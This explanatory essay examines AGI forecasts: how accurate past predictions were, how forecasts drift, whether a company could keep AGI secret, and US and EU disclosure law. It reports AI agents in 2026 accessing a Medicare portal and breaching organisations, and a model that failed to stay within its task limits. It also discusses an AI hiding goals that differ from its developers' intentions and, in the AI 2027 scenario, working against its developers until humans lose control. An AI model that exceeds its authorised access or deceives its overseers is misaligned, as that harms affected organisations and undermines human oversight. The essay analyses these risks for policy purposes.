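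A reader objected that the steps are strongly related, since cheap AGI would give companies a strong reason to build more chip factories. The reply was that the 46% estimate already allowed for this and would otherwise have been much lower. Allowing for it is correct, but judging a late step then requires imagining a world in which all the earlier steps have succeeded. Forecasters who picture that world as too similar to the present will give each step too low a probability.

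In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but left the answers out of its published highlights. Metaculus users ranked a war over Taiwan as the top factor. Such a war would cut the supply of chips, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones.

### Does capability spread quickly through the economy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". They expect it to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms have to reorganise their work and regulators and courts have to decide who is responsible for mistakes. In July 2026, Narayanan argued in his keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), that this view holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such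 as AI that rapidly improves itself. Even then, he argued, nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Their opponents answer that software spreads much faster than electricity did. A factory had to buy motors and rearrange its machines to use electricity, but an office can start using a new model the day it comes out. Very capable AI might also help with its own deployment.

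Measurements of AI's effect on work are mixed so far. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but worse work on tasks beyond them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI, though they believed it had made them 20% faster. METR's 2026 estimates show a modest speed-up. Researchers in Denmark found that AI had hardly any effect on the labour market up to early 2024.

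All three studies used older models, and none shows what a much more capable AI would do. Few people use the best models in their work. Karpathy estimates that about 20 million do so in programming and mathematics, or roughly one person in 400 worldwide. National statistics could therefore miss large gains among these users, but the low number could also mean that serious use of AI spreads slowly.

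This dispute greatly affects forecasts that date AGI by its economic effects. Ana, the invented forecaster, expected AGI in a laboratory by 2030 but visible economic effects only by 2045. With the same laboratory date, someone who thinks AI will spread as fast as a popular app might expect the effects in 2032, and someone who thinks it will spread like electricity might expect them in 2060. Slow adoption could also delay AGI itself, because AI companies need revenue, or investors who expect it, to pay for the next generation of chips.

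### Who gains from which date

80,000 Hours points out that early dates help AI companies raise money and that the people who run them are likely to believe in the technology. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, he mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of his company's chips and that another 400,000 were on the way. Hassabis has acknowledged that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously.

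Critics have interests too. LeCun founded AMI Labs to develop world models, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. That investment will be easier to justify if LLMs disappoint. Marcus has campaigned for hybrid systems for years and would like the credit for them. Each side also questions the other's motives. Marcus attributes the companies' silence about their conventional code to ego and fundraising, while LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that people working on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push".

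A forecaster's motives don't refute their arguments. Whether text is easier to predict than video doesn't depend on who owns shares in AMI Labs, and anyone can check how fast models have improved. Motives matter more when a forecast relies on evidence outsiders can't see. An executive who forecasts AGI in two years because of an unreleased model may be the best-informed person in the debate, but others have good reason to discount the forecast until they can test the model.

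For each dispute, the table lists results that should change a fair-minded person's mind. The dates are rough guesses. The test of new kinds of work is adapted from a proposal by Sarma and colleagues, who think the dispute over economic spread will be the hardest to settle gradually.

| Dispute | Should move someone who expects AGI soon | Should move someone who expects it late | When |
|---|---|---|---|
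| Can present methods handle new kinds of work? | Models that cost $10 billion or more to train still fail at unfamiliar tasks | Models learn an unfamiliar office job as quickly as a new employee does | 2027–2029 |
| Will AI become reliable? | Success rates on long jobs level off below what employers would accept | Agents finish nine out of ten week-long jobs in ordinary firms without help | 2027–2028 |
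| Will inputs keep growing? | Spending on training levels off and gains in ability slow with it | Abilities keep improving at the present rate despite shortages of text and power | By the end of 2028 |
| Will AI spread quickly? | Firms can buy very capable AI for five years, but productivity barely changes | Productivity rises sharply within two or three years of such an AI going on sale | The 2030s, if such an AI exists by then |

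## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Nobody can yet score an AGI forecast the way Metaculus scores an election forecast. Scoring requires an outcome that people agree on, and those who say AGI arrived in 2026 haven't persuaded most of the others. A forecaster whose median is 2047 also gives some probability to many earlier and later years, so no single arrival year would prove them wrong. Even if people agreed on an arrival date, a forecaster could have got that one question right by luck. Researchers therefore check predictions whose dates have passed and forecasts of smaller milestones, and they can also look at how forecasts change over time.

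### Predictions that have expired

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". In 1985 they were still far from that capability. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates Simon's sentence to 1960 and notes that Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. Simon's claim about what machines could do was wrong, but he wasn't predicting an economy without workers.

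The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosive growth in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, 16 years later than his first date. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, was more careful and said in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years", a range too wide to use for planning or to prove wrong before 2477.

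A famous failed forecast attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky may not be his. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky said the magazine had made up the quotation, and Muehlhauser found enough other errors in the article to take his denial seriously.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, but 34 of the 95 dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the work seem important but too distant to embarrass the predictor during their career.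 The data gave little support to another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like the 15 predictions that had already failed, but both comparisons turned out to be faulty.

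In AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Katja Grace explained the first problem with Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts. The spreadsheet had no column for expertise, so they had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or a philosophical argument. As a result, five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

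Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 36% overall. The predictions still cluster, but it now takes a 15-year window to capture the share that a 10-year window captured before, and the clustering depends heavily on the predictor's profession.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes a subtler flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in each of the years 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2015, three of the nine predictions have failed: the 10-year ones from 1990 and 2000, and the 20-year one from 1990. The failed predictions were for an average of 13 years ahead, compared with 20 for all nine. Failed predictions are therefore usually shorter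 than the rest, even if people never change how they predict. If the two groups look alike, recent predictors are probably doing something different from earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

Nor does a date that always stays twenty years away prove that forecasters are ignoring the evidence. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already, will always have a median about twenty years ahead:

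0.966²⁰ ≈ 50%

That would be a reasonable view for someone who thinks AI depends on a discovery that could come at any time, but harder to defend for someone who thinks it depends on steadily growing computing power, because then each year should bring the date closer.

The collection is also narrow. AI Impacts cut the 95 dated predictions to 65, mostly by removing duplicates and survey results. Muehlhauser counts 18 of these from a close-knit group of futurists and 23 from one series of interviews. A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, described in AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, is a better guide to early opinion. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The first two groups were wrong, as their deadlines passed in 1992 and 2022. But the largest group was right to expect a longer wait, so Simon and Good were not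 typical of their field.

People who volunteer predictions tend to expect AGI sooner than others do. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, public statements give dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. This is a good reason to discount a date that a researcher or executive announces unprompted, but a weaker reason to discount a survey.

### Milestones on the way

More recent forecasts have often placed the arrival of particular AI abilities too late rather than too early. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers expected AI to write high-school essays better than people by 2026. Teachers were already worrying about essays written by ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

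The most thorough test so far comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasts of computing costs went into Cotra's model. Over four months, superforecasters and experts made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. According to Hadshar, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

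By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of the four main AI questions.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
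| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so one surprise would be weak evidence of poor forecasting. Four in the same direction are stronger evidence, though not four times as strong, because the same rapid improvement in language models caused them all. Both groups clearly underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more.

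The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. A general reluctance to predict change therefore probably doesn't explain why they underestimated AI progress.

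Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a forecaster should have a specific reason to depart from a well-measured trend.

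The tournament also asked when an advanced AI system would arrive, defined by tests much like those in Metaculus' harder question but with the Atari game in place of the model car. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the median of nine AI experts was 2046. The superforecasters had also been more surprised by AI's progress, which counts somewhat against their later date, but nine people are too few to represent AI experts.

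The Institute's later panel, LEAP, also underestimated how well models would do. It forecast a best score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive-programming benchmark, and models reached 33%. The comparison is rough because the benchmark has more than one set of problems, and a model may score much higher on one than on another.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. Its authors estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their story, and later gave a figure of "more like 75%". At those rates, a year of progress in the story would take about 18 or 16 months. The authors were grading their own work, and combining many predictions into one percentage takes a lot of judgement, but they probably wouldn't exaggerate their own error. The story also predicted faster progress than their median forecasts did, so comparing events with those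 medians would be a better test of their forecasting.

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. The superforecasters of 2022 made the larger errors, because they thought a gold-medal result by mid-2025 was almost impossible. A scenario that predicted progress a third too fast was much closer to what happened.

### Does short-range skill carry over?

Metaculus has published an analysis of its own record on AI questions. For yes-or-no questions it used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A 70% forecast for something that happens scores 0.3² = 0.09, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

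On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, the community's average score was 0.207. On 88 questions about quantities and dates, it scored 0.096 on a roughly comparable scale. Someone who treated every possible answer as equally likely would have scored 0.172 on those 88 questions. The analysis was a reply to a critic who had looked at fewer questions and called the yes-or-no record close to chance.

It is better than chance, but 50% is an easy standard to beat. If 30% of the questions had the answer "yes", someone who knew only that and always said 30% would score

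0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

which is almost the same as the community's score. On the other hand, a perfect forecaster would also score 0.21 on questions whose outcomes really had a 70% chance. A score of 0.207 could therefore mean good forecasting of hard questions or mediocre forecasting of easier ones. The result for quantities and dates is more convincing.

Metaculus also calculates a forecast that gives more weight to users with good records and makes the combined probabilities more extreme. On short-range questions, this forecast did better than the community's when the answer was yes or no, scoring 0.182, but slightly worse when the answer was a quantity or date, scoring 0.103.

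The question of when AGI will arrive is very different from the questions forecasters have answered accurately. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts do best at repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. Forecasting AGI offers neither repetition nor quick feedback. Metaculus staff warn that a good record on AI questions doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular one.

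The Institute found in its tournament data that participants who had been more accurate on the 38 resolved questions held much the same range of views about catastrophes by 2100 as those who had been less accurate. The comparison covered beliefs about risk, not AGI dates, but it does not support the idea that good short-range forecasters agree about the distant future.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. An affirmation would favor the experts' forecast, but the lack of one wouldn't show which group forecast better, because the superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and the experts 91%, which is too small a difference.

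### Which way forecasts move

Forecasters can also make mistakes that show up before the answer is known. Suppose Ana gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035. She expects next year's news to raise that figure to 60% or lower it to 20%, and thinks the two equally likely. Her expected forecast next year is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

A forecaster who expects her later estimates to average 50% already has a reason to say 50% today. A sound forecaster therefore expects her revisions to average zero, and someone who keeps revising in the same direction is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence.

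This rule applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed year, not to the median date, and the average has to include futures in which AGI arrives. With each year that passes without AGI or other news, a forecaster's median should move later.

Most median forecasts for AGI have moved earlier since 2020. Cotra's went from 2050 to 2040 in two years, AI Impacts' from 2060 to 2042 between its 2022 and 2024 surveys, and that of Metaculus' general question from about fifty years away to 2030. The Metaculus forecasts seem the clearest case of slow updating, because they kept moving earlier even after a large revision. A team in the 2022 tournament noted that the Metaculus date for AGI had moved 15 years earlier in recent months, to 2042, and it has since moved another 12 years earlier.

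This is suggestive, but the three movements aren't independent, because the same few products, above all ChatGPT, surprised everyone at about the same time. A forecaster who in 2020 gave a 10% chance to progress this fast would also have had to move their date earlier again and again, even if 10% was a reasonable estimate. And people study the drift in AGI forecasts partly because AI has advanced so quickly. They pay less attention to forecasts of technologies that disappointed, like carbon capture, where the predicted dates would move later.

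Recent movements have been less consistent. Metaculus' date for the general system slipped by almost a year in the autumn of 2025 before moving earlier again, and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians did much the same. Readers therefore can't assume that forecasters are still lagging behind and subtract a few more years from today's median of 2030.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives. Investors who expect it soon pay for more chips and larger training runs, which may make it arrive sooner. Governments that believe the same forecast may restrict development and delay AGI.

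Failed forecasts may have slowed the field. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. In 1984, during the next boom, senior researchers warned colleagues that exaggerated expectations could cause an "AI winter". Muehlhauser leaves open how much hype and disappointment affected funding, and some historians describe the decade from 1975 as a boom.

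This feedback makes forecasts harder to score. If a forecast of AGI by 2030 frightens governments into a long pause, the forecaster will look wrong in 2030 even if AGI would otherwise have arrived by then. A conditional forecast avoids this unfairness. The AI Futures Project's forecast, for example, assumes that nothing slows development down. But if governments do slow it down, the condition fails and nobody will be able to score the forecast.

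## Could AGI exist before the public knew?

An AI company could probably keep AGI secret for several months, perhaps longer. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists, and he expects them to keep AGI quiet for longer. None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union would require a company to announce AGI.

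Even a gap of three to nine months matters to forecasters who rely on public models. If time horizons double every four months, a model that is three to nine months ahead has a horizon longer by a factor of

2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7 to 2^(9/4) ≈ 4.8

When the best public model can complete 16-hour tasks half the time, the best private model may be able to complete 27- to 76-hour tasks at the same rate.

### Four dates for one system

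Suppose that on 1 March 2029 a company finishes training a model that meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Staff test it and agree on 1 May that it qualifies. The company's leaders brief the White House on 1 August and tell the public on 1 December. A forecaster who had correctly predicted March 2029 would seem nine months too early, and Metaculus would record a date in December.

The steps can also come in a different order. A newspaper might publish the story before any official has heard it, or people might agree only years later that a system already on sale was AGI. The table lists reasons each gap might be long or short.

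| Gap | Reasons for a long gap | Reasons for a short gap |
|---|---|---|
| From existence to recognition by staff | Long tasks take time to test, and staff disagree about what counts as AGI | Staff use the model every day and notice what it can do |
| From recognition to telling a government | Leaders fear that officials will slow the company down or shut it down | Leaders want help with security, energy or money |
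| From telling a government to telling the public | Leaders fear a backlash, rivals and thieves, or want more time for safety tests | The company wants customers, investors and recruits, or an employee talks |

A company also has a reason to keep the model for its own research. Suppose the model doubles the company's overall rate of progress and rivals have nothing like it. After six months of secrecy, the company has made a year's progress and its lead has grown by six months. If it sells the model, rivals can use it to speed up their own work. But sales bring in money for chips, and a company that gives them up needs investors who will pay for research they may not be allowed to see.

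Kokotajlo expects the project's leaders to tell the White House fairly early, even if their motives are bad. If they hid the project from the president and an employee revealed it, the president might shut it down. A president who already knew about the project, and had agreed that it must be kept from China, would be more likely to treat the employee as a traitor. If Kokotajlo is right, knowledge within the government could be limited to a handful of people around the president, with Congress and most agencies unaware.

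### Models that few people could use

AI companies already use models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, which policy researchers call internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. Some versions comply with any request, and a company may let a model read its private code, change experimental programs or start new training runs. An outsider who tests the public version therefore can't assume that the company's staff are using the same system.

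In 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access to it, so the public learned about a model it couldn't use. METR tested an early version in March and added it to its public chart on 8 May. METR's staff therefore had evidence about one of the world's most capable models some weeks before the chart's readers did.

OpenAI revealed another model by announcing its results. In September it announced an unreleased model's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same model. Mathematicians could check the proofs, but they couldn't test the model on their own problems to find out what else it could do.

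The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra's problems mainly because someone talked to the press. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in late September that the company was shelving it, and Live Science described the decision as a response to safety concerns.

None of these models is known to be AGI, and the examples can't include any model that is still secret. But they show that the best model on sale needn't be the best in existence. Andrej Karpathy's estimate that only about 5,000 people have access to the most capable AI agents suggests the same.

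### How long companies kept incidents private

Nobody has measured how long a company would take to disclose AGI, but three incidents from 2026 show how long companies took to disclose that an AI system had gained access to computers it should not have entered.

| Incident | When it happened | Who told whom | Time before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AI accessed a Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, which knew in August, told the US government on 10 September and had disclosed that its agents probed government sites by 25 September | About 14 weeks |
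| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | Anthropic told the public on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Google's AI was involved in a breach | May | The press told the public, and Google confirmed it about 19 September | About four months |

The government heard about the Medicare incident 12 weeks after it happened. OpenAI itself did not know until 1 August at the earliest, more than six weeks after the incident. Companies may be similarly slow to recognise a new ability, especially if it appears only when staff give a model an unusual task or better tools.

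The delay for AGI could be longer than these. A breach affects another organisation, which may notice it and complain, whereas an AGI doing a company's research has no obvious victim. The table also leaves out any incident that is still secret. But a company might disclose AGI sooner than a breach, because it would be proud of AGI and embarrassed by a breach. The lags of three to four months fit the lower part of Kokotajlo's range, but three incidents are too few to confirm it.

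### The case against secrecy

Kokotajlo worries most that too few people would check whether a secret AGI was safe. He expects a few dozen employees to be responsible for finding out whether it can be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which of their warnings matter. If the AI does most of the research, the company also needs fewer human researchers, which leaves fewer people who might notice a problem or object.

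Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Some of its physicists feared that a test would ignite the atmosphere, and a small group had to calculate whether it would. He expects people on an AGI project to have equally serious arguments, with much less that they can calculate. Engineers can use the laws of physics to predict a rocket's path, but nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire during training.

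He thinks the most likely result is that leaders will trust an AI whose goals differ from what they intended. Such an AI might hide this, and if it is more capable than its developers and controls important systems, one such failure could cause a catastrophe. This conclusion depends on how likely hidden failures are, which is disputed, and more reviewers help only if outsiders can detect what insiders miss. But even if the danger is much smaller than he thinks, asking a few dozen people with a stake in the project to find every problem is a poor plan.

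Kokotajlo also worries that a group with sole control of AGI could use it to take over a government. The group could start with something smaller, such as asking its AI how to avoid a trial for reckless decisions the group had already made. Kokotajlo used to think the answer was for good people to build AGI first, but he now thinks even they would be tempted to abuse it.

Kwon and Casper add that private decisions eventually affect everyone, because companies use today's internal models to build tomorrow's public ones. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies must give regulators detailed trial plans before testing a drug. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, describes internally deployed systems as the least transparent to AI researchers. It also acknowledges a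 significant lack of information about how companies use these systems, so even specialists must partly guess.

A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, doubts that a secret project could get far ahead of everyone else, because that would require a sudden jump in ability instead of ordinary acceleration. The technology would also be so valuable that many competitors would be trying to build it. This is a good reason to expect rivals to catch up, but they might not do so within months, and several companies could each keep a similar system private.

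### The case for keeping some things secret

Kokotajlo once believed that openness about AGI would be harmful because an announcement would make rivals race harder, and whoever cut the most corners on safety might win. He changed his mind because he now thinks rivals are racing nearly as hard as they can anyway.

Kokotajlo also expects the Chinese government to find out, no matter what the company does to prevent it. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he reports that security experts at major AI companies have told him that China has probably already penetrated those companies and could take what it wanted. If the experts are right, secrecy mostly keeps information from people in the company's own country.

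That argument works less well for other rivals. A smaller American company may have no spies, and it would learn where to spend its money from an announcement that a particular approach works. Criminals may not have the skill to steal a model, either. So a company can have good reasons to hide its training methods and its weights, the numbers in a trained model that anyone would need to run a copy.

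Safety testing is a reason to delay a model's release, and sometimes the publication of details. If a model finds a fault in widely used software, the software's owner needs time to fix it before criminals learn about the fault. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra also looks safer than selling it. But a company can withhold a model without hiding its existence, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

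Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which a company whose models reached an agreed score on certain tests would have to publish its best internal results. It would also have to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. Finally, it would have to publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, which employees could criticise in public without asking permission. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

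Giving 10,000 people access to a system would be expensive and would make leaks more likely. The company could publish test results at little cost, and a foreign government would learn little from them that its spies couldn't find out. The company therefore has a much stronger case for keeping the weights secret than for hiding what the system can do, at least once it has had a few months to deal with urgent dangers.

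### How the news gets out in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that tells the public about its AI twice, once voluntarily and once because it is forced to. In January 2027, OpenBrain keeps a model called Agent-2 for its own research. Only a small group of staff, some government officials and Chinese spies know the model's full abilities. OpenBrain shows it to the government in February, partly because officials would probably find out anyway and be annoyed. China steals the model's weights soon afterwards.

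By March OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder. In July, after rivals release models that approach Agent-2's abilities, OpenBrain announces AGI. It sells the public a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, and keeps Agent-3 for its own use. In this part of the story, competition ends the secrecy after about four months.

In the story, OpenBrain's next model, Agent-4, does most of the company's research by September, and the public hasn't heard of it. In October an employee gives the *New York Times* an internal memo with evidence that Agent-4 may be working against its developers. The report causes a public backlash, Congress demands answers, and the government sets up a committee to oversee the company. The story has two endings. In one the committee lets the work continue and people lose control of the AI, and in the other the committee slows the work down.

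The story shows how much might depend on one employee. If nobody had leaked the memo, the same few people would have decided what to do about Agent-4, and the public would have found out only if something went wrong. But a story isn't evidence about what will happen, and this one's author also wrote the essay against secrecy.

### How officials reacted in RAND's exercises

RAND has tested how officials and experts might respond to such news. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior advisers who must recommend what the US president should do. Rich Girven writes that RAND ran 52 two-hour sessions in a year, using nine scenarios.

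*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first hear from American intelligence agencies that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims it has already crossed a threshold for AGI and asks the government for direct support.

The participants first struggled to decide whether to believe the claims. They wanted the government to be able to judge for itself what a system could do and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. How quickly they thought the government had to act depended partly on what each meant by AGI. Those who expected a large advantage for whoever built it first wanted an aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Others worried more about safety and were willing to give up some of America's lead to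 reach an understanding with China.

Participants often favoured investment and looser energy rules, and they discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. If real officials reacted this way, a company would have a good reason to tell them about AGI early, and perhaps to exaggerate. The government could find a false claim as hard to deal with as concealed AGI.

Other scenarios led to similar requests for preparation. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2025) found in four runs about rogue AI agents that participants wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2026) ran ten sessions with 119 participants on viruses designed with AI. In Two Moonshots, though, the company comes forward voluntarily, so the exercise can't show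 whether officials would discover an AGI that a company wanted to hide.

### What companies must disclose

The laws that come closest to requiring disclosure are about catastrophic risk. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps to make weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

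New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same definitions, and Illinois based much of its SB 315 on both laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

| Law | Reports about internal models | Deadline for reporting incidents | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | 15 days, to the same office | The company's safety framework, and anonymised information about incidents each year from 2027 |
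| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Risk summaries to a new state office every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | 72 hours, to the same office | The company's safety framework, and anonymised information about incidents each year from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Regular risk summaries to the state emergency agency | 72 hours, to the agency and the attorney general | The company's safety framework and redacted audit reports |
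| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A general safety framework, but detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, to the EU's AI Office | Summaries where they are needed to assess or reduce risk |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reaching AGI doesn't trigger any of these deadlines. An AI that can do the work of accountants, lawyers and programmers may be AGI under OpenAI's charter without posing a catastrophic risk as the laws define it. But a system that capable would probably also be good at hacking or biology, so the company's risk summaries might give officials a strong hint.

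The company in the earlier example, which finishes training on 1 March 2029, might send its next risk summary under California's law on 31 March. A few state officials could then learn that it had a powerful new model, but they would not receive the test results. The summary is exempt from the state's public records law. The company would have to publish a report on the model only when it let outsiders use it, which might be nine months later or never.

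California's duty to report incidents is also narrow. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Access to a government portal doesn't obviously qualify if it injures nobody, so a company could take months to disclose it without breaking this law.

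Kwon and Casper point out other gaps. California and New York both require companies to review risks before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Companies also decide for themselves when they have changed a model enough to require a new disclosure. They might improve it a little every day and never make a single change large enough to count. New York will require large developers to register, but its list won't include their unreleased models.

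Illinois requires independent audits, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies as the main difference from the other two states. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* says the audits will be annual and assess compliance with the law. An auditor might come across a secret model while checking how the company manages internal risks. But the auditor would be deciding whether the company had followed the rules, not whether it had built AGI, and the company could remove sensitive passages before publishing the report.

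The EU's AI Act may cover models that companies use only internally, but nobody has tested how far. It applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use", which Kwon and Casper read as including internal deployment in the EU. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, though they doubt that this covers AI used to develop commercial products faster. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. But if a model never reaches the market, regulators mainly receive reports of serious incidents and a general description of the company's procedures.

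A regulator with strong powers can still fail to find a secret model. A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but the department would first have to know which company to ask. The bill's ban on deploying AI without complying would apply only when a model left the developer's custody, so Kwon and Casper think a company could break the rules internally for years before anyone noticed.

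### Who may speak out

An employee might tell a regulator when the company doesn't. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, update the employee monthly and share the reports with senior management every quarter.

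These protections cover only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who discovers that the company has AGI may not qualify, although California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking still applies. But keeping AGI secret isn't in itself a violation. The law also doesn't list journalists among those an employee may tell, so the employee in *AI 2027* who gave a memo to a newspaper couldn't rely on these provisions.

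Illinois also protects whistleblowers, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's act. Even a protected employee has to recognise the danger, know the rules and accept a risk to their career. California fines companies up to $1 million for failing to publish or report required information, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to be fined.

### What listed companies owe investors

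Securities law protects investors and doesn't mention AGI. In the United States, a publicly traded company must file regular reports and announce certain events, such as a material cybersecurity incident, within days. But it has no general duty to disclose every important fact as soon as the company learns of it. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence breaks the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company has said misleading.

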